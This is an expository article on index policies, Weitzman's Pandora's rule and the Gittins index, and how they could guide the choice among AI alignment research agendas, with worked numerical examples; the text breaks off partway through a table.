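# Index policies for choosing research agendas: the Gittins index, Weitzman's rule and AI alignment research

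## Choosing research agendas under uncertainty

An index policy is a rule for dividing limited effort among projects of uncertain value. It assigns each project a number that depends on that project alone, and the next stretch of work goes to the project with the highest number. Two such rules are provably optimal under strict assumptions. Weitzman's rule, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, applies to a search among uncertain projects that ends when the searcher adopts one. The Gittins index, named after the mathematician John Gittins, applies to effort spread over time among options whose value becomes clear gradually. Research planning was among the first uses both men had in mind. AI alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue, is a newer candidate because many lines of work compete for few researchers and nobody knows which will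 prove useful.

A research lead with one team may have several research agendas to choose from. An agenda is a continuing line of work with a shared method and aim. One option is pragmatic interpretability, which Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes as applying light tools for reading and steering a model's internal activity to specific safety problems, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. Scalable oversight, a heading in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose outputs people cannot directly evaluate, for example by having models debate one another. Inoculation prompting means asking a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that a small bad habit does not grow into a general inclination to behave badly. Capability evaluations test whether a model can do, or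 tends to do, a particular thing. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers of this kind.

Each agenda has a theory of impact, a stated account of how the research would lead to safer AI, which can depend on many unproven assumptions. The theory for inoculation prompting in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) includes the assumptions that alignment is a superficial feature of a model and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. The lead can't settle such questions by reasoning alone. Some can be answered only by doing the research, so choosing an agenda also means choosing which questions to investigate.

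### Arms, priors and policies

The mathematical terms for this choice come from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". An arm is an option that somebody can work on repeatedly; Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* uses the word interchangeably with "action". Each research agenda is an arm, and one period of work on it, say a quarter of the team's time, is a pull. A policy is a rule for what to do next, given everything seen so far. For example, "Work on interpretability for a year, then move to evaluations unless a probe has caught a planted flaw" is a policy. A plan that ignores all results is also a policy, though usually a poor one.

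Before work on an agenda begins, the lead holds a prior, a probability distribution over what the agenda might pay. Results then change it by Bayes' rule. Suppose that each quarter of work either yields a usable result or doesn't, with a fixed but unknown success rate, and that the lead starts out treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures the expected success rate is

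(s + 1) / (s + f + 2),

a formula that Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, applies to drug trials. An untried agenda starts at 1/2. Two successes and three failures bring it to 3/7, about 0.43. Six successes and seven failures give 7/15, about 0.47, and they also leave a much narrower spread of plausible rates. Both the average and the spread matter for what to do next.

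Exploration means working on an agenda mainly to learn from it, and exploitation means working on the agenda that looks best on present evidence. Most real work does some of each, and a good policy has to trade them off at every step, including future ones. This makes the full problem very large. If ten agendas can each be in one of twenty states of knowledge, there are 20¹⁰ joint states, about ten trillion, and a complete policy has to specify which agenda to work on in each.

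An index policy avoids this combinatorial explosion by scoring each project separately. In the notation of *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market* (2021), project i in state xᵢ gets a score Mᵢ(xᵢ) that depends only on the project's label and current state, and the policy always engages a project with the highest current score. Ten agendas with twenty states each then need only 200 scores. It isn't obvious that such a rule could be optimal, because a quarter spent on one agenda can't be spent on the others, so one would expect an agenda's score to depend on what else is available.

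### What expected value leaves out

The simplest index is expected value, which favors the agenda with the highest average reward. This can lead to a poor choice, as an invented example shows. Agenda A is certain to yield 5 units every quarter. Agenda B has a 0.4 probability of yielding 10 units every quarter and a 0.6 probability of never yielding anything, and the first quarter of work reveals which. The discount factor γ, the weight of next quarter's reward relative to this quarter's, is 0.9, which is steep discounting for a quarter but keeps the arithmetic simple.

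B's average is 4 a quarter, so ranking by expected value favours A, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 over an unlimited future. A team locked into B would expect only 40. But a team that tries B for one quarter and falls back on A if B turns out empty can expect

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0 + 0.9 × 50) = 67.

The gain from starting with B depends on the team learning something in the first quarter and being able to switch afterwards. If the first quarter taught nothing, the team would have no reason to switch and would do best to choose A from the start. If the team could not leave B, it would learn too late to act on the knowledge. An expected-value ranking leaves out both the learning and the option to switch, so it is right only for a lead who will learn nothing or cannot switch.

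The same effect can favor the option with the lower expected success rate even when both options have a record. Weber compares a drug with two successes and three failures to one with six successes and seven failures. The second has the higher expected success rate, 0.47 against 0.43, but with γ = 0.9 the first is the better choice for the next patient. Because there is less evidence about the first drug, it has a greater chance of turning out to be very good, and the doctor can drop it if it turns out bad. Russo (2023), in *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization*, describes the chance to play an arm many times if it proves good, and to abandon it quickly otherwise, as an option that is worth more when the arm's payoff is more uncertain, especially over a long horizon.

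Uncertainty about an agenda adds value only to the extent that work on the agenda resolves it, and only if someone will actually stop the work when the results are bad. The argument therefore does not support funding long shots in general.

### Two models of a research programme

In the bandit model, every period of work both pays and informs. At each step the lead picks one arm to continue. That arm yields a reward and moves to a new state, while every other arm freezes: it pays nothing and does not change. The aim is to maximise the expected discounted total,

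E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward from whichever arm the lead picked at time t. Weber's own list of applications includes a researcher who must divide time among favourite open problems. The Gittins index scores each arm by the sure payment per period that would be exactly as attractive as continuing it with the freedom to quit.

The other model comes from Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, who called it Pandora's problem. There are n closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside, and Pandora knows the odds for every box. Opening box i costs cᵢ and reveals its contents, possibly after a delay. She may stop whenever she likes, and on stopping she keeps the single best reward she has found, or a fallback that she had from the start. Leaving delays aside, she maximises

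E[ best reward found − total cost of the boxes opened ].

In Weitzman's problem, Pandora pays to open boxes and benefits only at the end, when she takes the reward from one of them. Weitzman's rule ranks the boxes by reservation price, the sure reward that would make her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box.

Ranking by expected value fails in this model too. In an example from *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), Pandora already has a reward of 10, and a closed box costs 1 to open and holds either 14 or nothing, with equal chances. She should open the box, because she can still take the 10 if it is empty, which makes her expected payoff 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 11. Ranking by expected value would have her stop at 10, because the box alone is worth 0.5 × 14 − 1 = 6.

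For a research agenda, the parts of the two models correspond to different things:

| | Bandit | Pandora's box |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | One quarter of the team's time on the agenda | One complete investigation of the agenda, at a known cost |
| Observation | That quarter's results, which shift the odds for later quarters | The full worth of the method that the agenda produces |
| Reward | The safety benefit of that quarter's output, which counts at once | The benefit of the one method that the developer adopts, which counts when the search ends |
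| End | None; effort can move between agendas indefinitely | Adoption of the best method found |

Capability evaluations look most like a bandit problem. A quarter's work can produce a test that a developer runs immediately, and the results give some idea of how many useful tests remain to be built. Pragmatic interpretability is probably similar, since the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes its theory of impact as producing monitoring and control tools with an immediate, measurable effect on real safety problems.

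Inoculation prompting is closer to a box in Weitzman's problem. A developer that needs one remedy for misbehaviour that spreads during training could pay to test this method and several rivals, then build only the best one into its training runs. It would get no return from testing the others. The comparison requires the methods to be substitutes, as in Weitzman's version, where the organisation uses at most one technology even if it develops several, so it would not fit two remedies that work better together.

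Scalable oversight falls between the models. A debate procedure may be of little practical use until it is reliable, so it yields little reward along the way, but evidence about its prospects arrives throughout and the team can give up partway. Weitzman listed "pay-as-you-go research", with the possibility of backing out, among the things his model omits. Scully and Terenin treat a simple version of it, a box with two stages, in which a first fee buys partial information about the contents and a second fee reveals them in full. A pilot study followed by a larger programme has roughly this shape. An index rule is still optimal there, because boxes, staged boxes and bandits are all cases of one problem, in which the decision-maker repeatedly advances one of several independent random processes and takes whatever reward or cost results. The choice between models is therefore less drastic than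 it looks. The lead mostly has to decide when the reward arrives and whether the agendas compete for a single place in the final product.

### Origins

Gittins came to the bandit problem from research management, having written his 1968 doctoral thesis on allocating resources in chemical research. He and Jones presented their paper on the index at a meeting of statisticians in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974. Many had thought the problem hopeless. Russo repeats a story from the mathematician Peter Whittle that it so drained Allied scientists during the war that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Weitzman's paper followed in 1979. Its first example is a research department that must find a cheaper way to produce a commodity and has two candidate technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop and has the higher expected saving.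 The best plan still starts with omega, which will probably fail but has a small chance of saving much more than alpha could. According to *Gittins-index heuristics for research planning* (1995), research planning was an important motivation for Gittins's work, but real planning problems often have features outside his framework, such as tasks that must come before others and tasks that influence one another.

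### Four assumptions

Both rules are simple because they make strong assumptions, and Weitzman warned that his rule's optimality depends on them "more crucially than might be supposed". Four of these assumptions matter most for alignment research.

The arms must be independent, meaning that work on one agenda neither changes another nor reveals anything about it. But alignment agendas may well share premises. If researchers on one agenda found that models deceive people readily without practice, that would count against inoculation prompting and any other agenda that assumes the opposite.

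The priors must be known. Scully and Terenin stress that Pandora knows the exact odds for each box before she starts, even though she does not know what is inside. No research lead knows such odds for alignment agendas, and even the broad surveys offer little basis for estimating them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) states that its writers are specialists in almost none of what it covers and spent only about two hours on each entry.

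Payoffs must be stationary, meaning that an agenda's prospects depend on its own state and not on the date, and that this state does not change while nobody works on the agenda. A shelved oil prospect might come close to meeting this condition, but a shelved technique for inspecting AI models might not if the models change in the meantime.

The Gittins index requires constant discounting, which means that each period of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the same γ. A reward ten periods away is therefore weighted by γ¹⁰, whatever the date. A research lead may believe that results will matter only if they arrive before a particular generation of AI systems, at a date nobody knows, and there may be no single γ that expresses this belief.

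## Weitzman's rule: which project to try first and when to stop

The developer in the earlier example, which will build only one remedy for misbehaviour into its next training run, can treat its choice as a case of Pandora's problem. Testing candidate i costs cᵢ, paid at the start, and after tᵢ periods reveals vᵢ, the benefit of adopting that candidate. The fallback is an existing remedy that works tolerably well.

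After each result the developer can stop or go on, and if it goes on it must pick the next candidate. Because the candidates are independent, the only thing it needs to remember about past tests is the best reward so far, y. Let S be the set of untested candidates and V(S, y) the most the developer can expect from that point on. Then

V(S, y) = max{ y, maxᵢ ( −cᵢ + γ^tᵢ · E[ V(S without i, max(y, vᵢ)) ] ) }.

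The first term is the value of stopping. The second is the value of testing the best next candidate, waiting for the result, and continuing with one fewer candidate. In principle, one can solve this backwards, starting from sets with a single candidate left. But the number of sets doubles with each added candidate, so thirty candidates give more than a billion sets. Weitzman showed how to get the optimal policy from just thirty separate calculations, one for each candidate.

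### The reservation price

For each candidate in turn, imagine that the developer has a sure reward z in hand and nothing else left to test, and ignore delay for the moment. Stopping gives z. Testing gives the larger of v and z, less the cost. The reservation price is the z at which the two are equal:

z = E[max(v, z)] − c.

Subtracting z from both sides and rearranging gives

c = E[max(v − z, 0)].

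The right-hand side is the average amount by which the candidate would beat z, counting any shortfall as zero. As z rises, this average falls steadily towards zero, so for any positive cost exactly one z solves the equation. The box in the earlier example costs 1 to open and holds 14 or nothing with equal chances. The equation is then 1 = 0.5 × (14 − z), so z = 12. The box is therefore worth opening for someone holding 10 but not for someone holding 13.

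If the result takes t periods to arrive, the searcher also has to wait for whatever she ends up with, including the reward she already had. The comparison becomes z = −c + γ^t · E[max(v, z)], which rearranges to Weitzman's general version:

c = γ^t · E[max(v − z, 0)] − (1 − γ^t) · z.

The last term is the loss from waiting, which is larger for someone who already holds a large reward. A slow project therefore has a lower reservation price than a quick one with the same odds and cost.

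Weitzman called the resulting policy Pandora's rule. It has two parts:

- **Selection:** if any test is worth running, the next one is the untested candidate with the highest reservation price.
- **Stopping:** once the best reward in hand exceeds every remaining reservation price, stop and take it.

Weitzman proved by induction on the number of closed boxes that no other policy does better than his rule. Earlier work on search had mostly dealt with identical boxes, for which the only question is when to stop. He showed that when the boxes differ, the same cutoff, computed separately for each box, also gives the order in which to open them.

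Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) point out in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* that the searcher can fix the order before opening any box, and her results determine only how far down the list she goes. The standard for stopping falls as the search continues, because the candidates with the highest reservation prices come first. A remedy that would not have ended the developer's search in the first month may be good enough to end it in the sixth. The fallback doesn't affect the order either, but the searcher never opens boxes whose reservation prices are below it. If the existing remedy improves from 10 to 12.5, the box with a reservation price of 12 drops out.

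### Alpha and omega

The research department's choice between alpha and omega shows the rule at work. Weitzman set the interest rate at 10 per cent per period, so γ = 1/1.1, and the fallback is zero. His other figures make alpha look like the obvious choice:

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 15 | 20 |
| Duration | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equal chances | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
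| Average saving | 77.5 | 48 |

If the department could develop only one of them, the choice would be easy:

alpha alone: −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 55)/1.1 = 55.5

omega alone: −20 + (0.2 × 240)/1.1² = 19.7

Now let it develop both, one after the other, stopping when it likes. Suppose it starts with alpha. If alpha saves 100, going on to omega would be worth −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 100)/1.1² = 85.8, so the department should stop. If alpha saves only 55, going on is worth −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55)/1.1² = 56.0, slightly more than 55, so it should develop omega as well. The whole plan is worth

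−15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 56.0)/1.1 = 55.9.

Suppose instead that it starts with omega. If omega saves 240, nothing alpha could do would improve on that, and the search is over. If omega saves nothing, the department develops alpha, which is worth 55.5 from there. This plan is worth

−20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55.5)/1.1² = 56.3.

So the department should start with the project that has an 80% chance of failing and, on its own, is worth about a third as much as the other.

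Pandora's rule gives the same order without any comparison of plans. To find alpha's reservation price, replace its low payoff by z, since anyone already holding z would keep it in preference to 55:

z = −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5z)/1.1, so 0.6z = 33.5 and z ≈ 55.8.

For omega, the zero payoff drops out in the same way:

z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8z)/1.1², so 0.41z = 23.8 and z ≈ 58.0.

Omega has the higher reservation price, so it comes first. The stopping decisions match too. If a department wrongly began with alpha and found a saving of 55, it should go on to omega, whose reservation price is 58.0. If it found a saving of 100, it should stop, because 100 is well above that price.

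The reason is easier to see without the delays, a version that Beyhaghi and Cai work through. The reservation prices are then 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. A department that starts with alpha should always go on to develop omega, because even alpha's higher payoff of 100 is below 140, so it always pays for both projects. A department that starts with omega skips alpha whenever omega succeeds. Both orders lead to the same best technology, but starting with omega saves alpha's cost of 15 one time in five, or 3 on average. This is the difference between the values of the two orders, 78 and 75.

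Without delays, starting with omega is better because its success would make alpha unnecessary, whereas omega would still be worth developing after alpha's best result. With the delays, a saving of 100 from alpha is enough to end the search, so omega's advantage is narrower. Weitzman distinguished a project's value from its place in the research order. Alpha is still the more valuable project, in the sense that losing it would hurt the department more. The best plan is worth 19.7 without alpha and 55.5 without omega.

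The difference matters for a funder with a tight budget, because Pandora's rule assumes that the searcher can open another box if the first disappoints. A funder who can afford only one investigation should choose alpha, since omega is the better first choice only when alpha can be investigated afterwards. More generally, if there is money for only some of the projects, the rule gives the right order for those chosen but does not identify which to choose.

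In this example, choosing the right order adds only 0.4 to a base of 56, and a small rise in the interest rate reverses that order. At 11 per cent instead of 10, alpha's reservation price would be about 54.8 and omega's about 54.1, so alpha would come first. Omega takes twice as long, so a higher rate lowers its reservation price more. An AI developer working against a short release schedule might reasonably reverse the order that a patient university group would choose.

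### Looking one step ahead

A natural repair to ranking by expected value is to compare each project with the reward already in hand and pick the one that would be best if only one more test were possible. This is one-step lookahead. It scores a project by its expected improvement on the best reward so far,

E[max(v − y, 0)] − c.

This is almost the equation for the reservation price, but y is the reward the searcher actually has, while z is the hypothetical reward at which the improvement would be zero.

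The full version of the example in Scully and Terenin has a third box, and it shows that the difference can change the decision. Pandora again holds 10. Besides the closed box from before, the "14 box", there is now an "18 box", which also costs 1 to open and holds 18 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The expected improvements are

14 box: 0.5 × (14 − 10) − 1 = 1

18 box: 0.2 × (18 − 10) − 1 = 0.6

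so a searcher who looks one step ahead opens the 14 box. If it is empty, she opens the 18 box, which still offers an expected improvement of 0.6. Altogether she can expect 11.3. But if she opens the 18 box first, and the 14 box only if the 18 box is empty, she can expect 11.4. The reservation prices are 12 for the 14 box and 13 for the 18 box, so Pandora's rule gives the better order.

It helps to list what each order earns in every case, after paying for the boxes opened:

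| What the closed boxes hold | Probability | 14 box first | 18 box first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both empty | 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 14 and nothing | 0.4 | 13 | 12 |
| Nothing and 18 | 0.1 | 16 | 17 |
| 14 and 18 | 0.1 | 13 | 17 |
| Average | | 11.3 | 11.4 |

A searcher who starts with the 18 box has to pay for a second box more often. Most of the gain that offsets this comes from the last case, in which both boxes hold prizes. In that case, a searcher who finds the 14 first is right to stop and never finds the 18. One-step lookahead cannot take this into account because it treats the next box as the last.

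The ranking by expected improvement also changes with the reward in hand. If Pandora held 11.5 instead of 10, the expected improvements would be 0.25 for the 14 box and 0.3 for the 18 box, and looking one step ahead would give the right order. The reservation prices stay at 12 and 13 whatever she holds. One-step lookahead can only get the order wrong. It stops at the right time, because a box offers a positive expected improvement exactly when its reservation price is higher than the reward in hand.

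A gap of 0.1 is small, but Scully and Terenin note that the gap can be arbitrarily large in other cases, citing a counterexample by Singla. To see how, suppose a lab needs one tool, worth 11. A large project costs 10 and is certain to produce it. Each of a hundred small projects costs 0.05 and has an independent 1 in 20 chance of producing it. Before the lab has the tool, the large project offers an improvement of 1 and each small project an improvement of 11/20 − 0.05 = 0.5. A lab that looks only one step ahead therefore funds the large project and nets 1.

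The lab would do far better to try the small projects one at a time. It would need about twenty attempts on average, at a total cost of about 1, which leaves it with almost 10. The reservation prices reflect this, at 10 for each small project and 1 for the large one. The ratio grows without limit as the large project's cost approaches 11 and the small ones become less likely to succeed, proportionally cheaper, and more numerous. A committee that judges each proposal separately, by what it would add to present knowledge, is close to making this mistake even if it estimates every project correctly.

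### Projects that succeed or fail

Many research proposals are roughly all-or-nothing, at least as their proponents describe them. Suppose that a project yields R with probability p and nothing otherwise, with no delay. Only success can beat z, so the equation for the reservation price becomes c = p(R − z), and

z = R − c/p.

This holds for any project worth testing on its own, meaning that pR exceeds c. If a lab had an unlimited supply of identical projects, it would need 1/p attempts on average to get its first success, at an average total cost of c/p, and would then collect R. The reservation price is therefore what the lab would net on average by trying these projects until one worked.

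Weitzman writes the same formula as (pR − c)/p, the expected net gain divided by the probability of success. If two projects have the same expected net gain, the one less likely to succeed should go first. Suppose a safe project has an 0.8 chance of yielding 10 and costs 4, while a long shot has a 0.1 chance of yielding 50 and costs 1. Each has an expected net gain of 4, but their reservation prices are 5 and 40 respectively. The expected net gain from the whole search is 7.6 if it starts with the long shot and 7.2 if it starts with the safe project. The difference is 0.4 because starting with the long shot saves the safe project's cost of 4 in the one case in ten where the long shot succeeds.

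When all the projects aim at the same prize R, their ranking depends only on c/p. The searcher should then start with the project with the highest probability of success per unit of cost, which is also the classic rule for finding a lost object. This might apply to several proposed ways of building one well-defined thing, such as a detector for a particular kind of planted flaw. A one-month attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success would go before a six-month attempt with a 30 per cent chance, because it has twice the chance of success per month.

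### Why long shots move up the list

Two general properties explain why the rule favours long shots so strongly. One is that outcomes below a project's reservation price don't affect that price. Alpha's low payoff is 55, just below its reservation price of 55.8. If that payoff were 0, the best plan would be worth 39.8 instead of 56.3, but alpha's reservation price would still be 55.8 and omega would still go first.

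Weitzman's explanation is that Pandora can open any box later, so the only reason to open one now is the chance that it ends the search. Low outcomes don't end the search, and they have the same effect on the reward she is left with if everything else fails, whether she opens the box early or late.

The other property is that a wider spread of payoffs with the same average can raise the reservation price but never lower it. The invented projects below all have a cost of 1 and an average payoff of 7, so they would tie in a ranking by expected value.

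| Prize | Probability of success | Expected net gain | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 28 | 0.25 | 6 | 24 |
| 70 | 0.1 | 6 | 60 |

Spread helps because the searcher can keep an unusually good result and discard an unusually bad one. But only spread that reaches above the reservation price helps, so an agenda that could never produce anything remarkable doesn't benefit from having a very uncertain worst case.

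For alignment research, this supports testing some agendas early even if they are unlikely to succeed, provided that a test takes few resources compared with the value of success and gives a clear answer. One candidate is the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is trying to find ways to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, so that developers could predict and correct misalignment. In *returning to arc* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. He also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

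With p = 0.1, the reservation price is R − 10c. Suppose a rival agenda also costs c to investigate but has an even chance of yielding a prize worth 20c. Its reservation price is 20c − 2c = 18c, so the long shot goes first if its own prize exceeds 28c. If the prize is exactly 28c, the two agendas tie for first, even though the long shot's expected net gain on its own is 1.8c, a fifth of the rival's 9c.

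The possibility of an early verdict matters a great deal here. The c in the formula is the cost of finding out whether the agenda works, and a year's salaries may be a small part of what the full programme would cost. If failure could stay invisible for a decade, the same 10 per cent chance would give a far lower reservation price. (Research that reveals its prospects gradually needs the Gittins index, which generalises the reservation price to projects with many stages.)

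There are reasons not to read this as an endorsement of ARC's agenda in particular. The 10 per cent figure comes from the person who runs the organisation, in a post that also recruits staff for it. Christiano presents the work as a backup in case existing methods break down, so its value depends on how other agendas turn out, whereas Weitzman's rule assumes that the boxes are independent. Still, the order may not depend much on the exact odds. The long shot, with a prize of 50 and a cost of 1, stays ahead of the safe project until its probability of success falls below about 0.022, less than a quarter of the original estimate. When the cost of a test is low, p can be considerably overestimated without changing the order. Overestimating R is more dangerous, because each unit by which the lead overstates the prize raises the reservation price by one unit.

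The agenda to test first also isn't necessarily the one to spend the most on. A long shot at the top of the list will usually fail, and the lab will then adopt an agenda further down. The rule doesn't justify continuing with the long shot after it fails, or dropping the dependable agendas to fund it.

### When a bad outcome does harm

Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher can discard a bad result without further loss. Pandora never has to take what is in a disappointing box, so the worst a project can do is waste its fee. Some alignment research may do more harm than that. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, mentions technical work that speeds up AI progress in general (a worry people have raised about interpretability and evaluations) and misleading work that creates a false sense of security. The list gives no estimate of how large these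 effects are, but its examples show that a failed agenda could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried it.

If the research itself causes the harm, the lab suffers it on opening the box, whatever it later adopts. The expected harm therefore belongs with the cost. Let failure do damage H. The reservation price of an all-or-nothing project becomes

z = R − (c + (1 − p)H)/p.

Each unit of harm from failure lowers the reservation price by 9 for a project with p = 0.1 and by 0.25 for one with p = 0.8. Suppose that failure of either project in the earlier comparison does damage of 5, a tenth of the long shot's prize. The safe project's reservation price falls from 5 to 3.75. The long shot's expected cost, now 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, exceeds its expected prize of 5, so the project that ranked first is no longer worth testing. The lower tail can therefore decide the order when failure does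 harm, though it had no effect when bad results were worth nothing.

A lead who estimates only the cost and the chance of a breakthrough will miss the possible harm, and the error will be largest for the agendas that the rule would otherwise put first. It seems reasonable to ask for an explicit estimate of that harm before giving any agenda priority because of its upside.

Investigating a project could also cause a catastrophic accident that ends the whole search and destroys all rewards, including those already in hand. Weitzman suggests in a footnote that the discount on a project can be read as the probability of such an accident. If that probability is a, γ^t in the general formula becomes 1 − a. An accident probability of 5 per cent lowers the long shot's reservation price from 40 to about 26, even though the chance of success without an accident is unchanged. This version counts only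 the lost rewards. Any expected direct damage from the accident would be added to the cost, as before.

Weitzman applies the same idea to a gold-mining machine that collects an amount G from a mine but may then break down for good, with probability q. It is best to work the mines in descending order of G/q, the gold per unit of breakdown risk. Research agendas that are useful at once but carry some chance of disaster would rank similarly, so one with a modest benefit and very low risk could go ahead of one with a much larger benefit and higher risk.

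Neither correction handles false security, in which a developer adopts an oversight method because it performed well in tests and discovers only later that it does not work. In Weitzman's problem, Pandora sees a box's true value when she opens it. Here, the test result would appear to be a high reward and end the search, although the true reward is negative. Adding the expected harm to the cost of testing does not fix this, because the harm comes from adopting the method, and a developer who tests it but adopts another avoids that harm.

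### What Weitzman left out

Weitzman himself listed the main omissions: learning about one project from the results of another, research paid for in instalments with the option of backing out, parallel work, risk aversion, rewards that may no longer be available if the searcher passes them over, rewards that arrive before the search ends, new opportunities that turn up at random, a binding time limit, and uncertain costs or durations. If costs vary at random and independently of everything else, they can be replaced by their averages with no other change. A time limit is more serious. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-box case in which following the order of reservation prices captures an arbitrarily small share of the achievable value.

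Weitzman still thought reservation prices could serve as a rough planning guide or a way to screen projects before investing in them. He expected "something like Pandora's Rule" to remain part of any optimal policy for sequential search, even with parallel work and the option to back out, but admitted this might be wishful thinking.

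## The Gittins index: when to continue, pause or drop an agenda

Most research agendas yield their results gradually, unlike Pandora's boxes. After each quarter, the lead can continue, pause or drop the work. The Gittins index scores such agendas. Like the reservation price, it comes from comparing an uncertain project with a guaranteed payoff.

### Comparing an agenda with a sure income

A team can find an agenda's Gittins index by comparing the agenda with an option that yields a fixed reward ν every quarter forever and teaches the team nothing. The team should work on the agenda, at least for a while, if ν is low, and take the fixed reward from the start if ν is high. The index is the value of ν at which both choices are equally good. Kleinberg (2017), in *Multi-Armed Bandits and the Gittins Index*, defines it as the highest fixed reward at which an optimal policy still pulls the uncertain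 arm (here, the agenda).

If the team is right to switch to the sure payment, it is also right to stay with it, because the sure payment never changes (Edwards, 2019, *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*). The agenda doesn't change either while nobody works on it, so the team would face the same choice next quarter. A policy for this small problem is therefore a rule for when to quit the agenda. Mathematicians call the quitting date a stopping time, written τ. It can depend on results so far ("stop after two empty quarters in a row") but not on future results.

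Compare a team that quits the agenda after τ quarters with one that takes the sure payment from the start. Both earn ν a quarter from τ onwards, so only the earlier quarters matter. Starting on the agenda is at least as good if some stopping rule gives

E[ (r₀ − ν) + γ(r₁ − ν) + … + γ^(τ−1)·(r_(τ−1) − ν) ] ≥ 0.

The index is the largest ν for which this is possible. Moving ν to the other side gives the second standard form, which Baas, Boucherie and Braaksma (2023), in *A Sampling-Based Gittins Index Approximation*, set beside the first:

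ν = max over τ ≥ 1 of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_(τ−1) ] / E[ 1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1) ].

The numerator is the expected discounted reward until the team quits, and the denominator is the expected discounted time spent. The index is therefore the highest rate of reward the team can get from the agenda by choosing when to quit. Quitting after one quarter gives a ratio equal to next quarter's expected reward, so the index is never lower than that.

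In his course notes, Russo follows Weber and interprets ν as a tax on each use of the arm. The index is the fair tax, at which a team would be indifferent between paying to work on the agenda at least once and quitting immediately.

Some writers make the sure alternative a single payment, G, which the team receives when it retires from the agenda. An income of ν a quarter forever is worth ν/(1 − γ), so ν = (1 − γ)G. At γ = 0.9, an index of 0.7 a quarter equals a lump sum of 7. Both forms rank agendas the same way because converting between them multiplies every agenda's index by the same positive number. Without discounting, a perpetual income has no finite value, so only the lump-sum form works. Weitzman's reservation price is the lump-sum index of a closed box.

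### An agenda that one quarter settles

Suppose that an agenda has a probability p = 0.2 of paying 1 every quarter for ever and otherwise never pays anything, and that the first quarter of work reveals which. Kleinberg calls this a collapsing arm. A team that tries the agenda once and then keeps the better option can expect

p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p)·γν/(1 − γ).

The first term covers the case in which the agenda pays. The second covers an empty quarter followed by the sure payment for ever. Taking the sure payment from the start is worth ν/(1 − γ). Setting the two equal and multiplying through by 1 − γ gives

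ν = p + (1 − p)γν, so ν = p/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. The agenda yields only 0.2 a quarter on average, yet the team should try it even if the alternative is a guaranteed 0.7 a quarter.

The ratio form gives the same answer and shows where the extra value comes from. A team that always stops after one quarter expects a reward of 0.2 in one unit of discounted time, and a team that never stops expects 2 in 10 units. Both rates are 0.2, because neither rule uses what the team learns in the first quarter. A team that stops only if the first quarter is empty also expects a reward of 2, but its expected discounted time is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, so its rate is about 0.71. The rate is higher because the team spends only one quarter on the agenda if it is worthless and gives up no reward if it is not.

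Agenda B from the first example had a 0.4 chance of yielding 10 a quarter. Its index is 10 × 0.4/(1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or about 8.7. Agenda A yields a certain 5 a quarter, so the team should try B first. They should skip the trial only if A yielded more than 8.7.

A long shot gains more from the freedom to quit than a safer agenda with the same average. If both average 0.2 a quarter, an agenda with an even chance of yielding 0.4 a quarter has an index of 0.36, while one with a one-in-fifty chance of yielding 10 has an index of 1.69. But Kleinberg shows that if an arm's expected reward changes only through learning, its index must be below its mean divided by 1 − γ, at least if rewards are never negative. This is because trying the arm yields only the mean in the first quarter, and being able to choose between the arm and its alternative afterwards can't be worth more than collecting from both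 at once.

At γ = 0.9 the ceiling is ten times the mean. If a lead expects an agenda to yield 0.3 a quarter on average, the ceiling is 3, so a lead with a sure alternative yielding 4 can turn the agenda down without estimating its spread. The ceiling doesn't apply to an agenda that yields nothing until somebody finishes building a tool, because its expected reward next quarter is zero however good its prospects are.

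### Continuing, pausing and dropping

With several agendas, results change only the index of the one in progress. When that index falls below the best rival's, the team switches to that rival. The paused agenda keeps its index, and the team returns to it if the rivals' indices all later fall below that level. The team drops an agenda for good in the special case where a rival's index can never fall that low, as with a sure payment.

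Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, describe an equivalent procedure. The research lead picks the agenda with the highest index, works on it until the stopping time that achieves its best ratio, and only then compares agendas again. That time comes when the agenda's index falls below its value at the start of that stretch of work. A lead who chose an agenda at an index of 8 has no reason to look at the alternatives while its index stays above 8.

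Their worked example also shows why a poor quarter need not be a reason to leave. An arm moves at random among four states, with known probabilities and γ = 0.75:

| State | Reward now | Most likely next state | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 (probability 0.8) | 21.25 |
| 2 | 19 | 1 (probability 0.5) | 20.37 |
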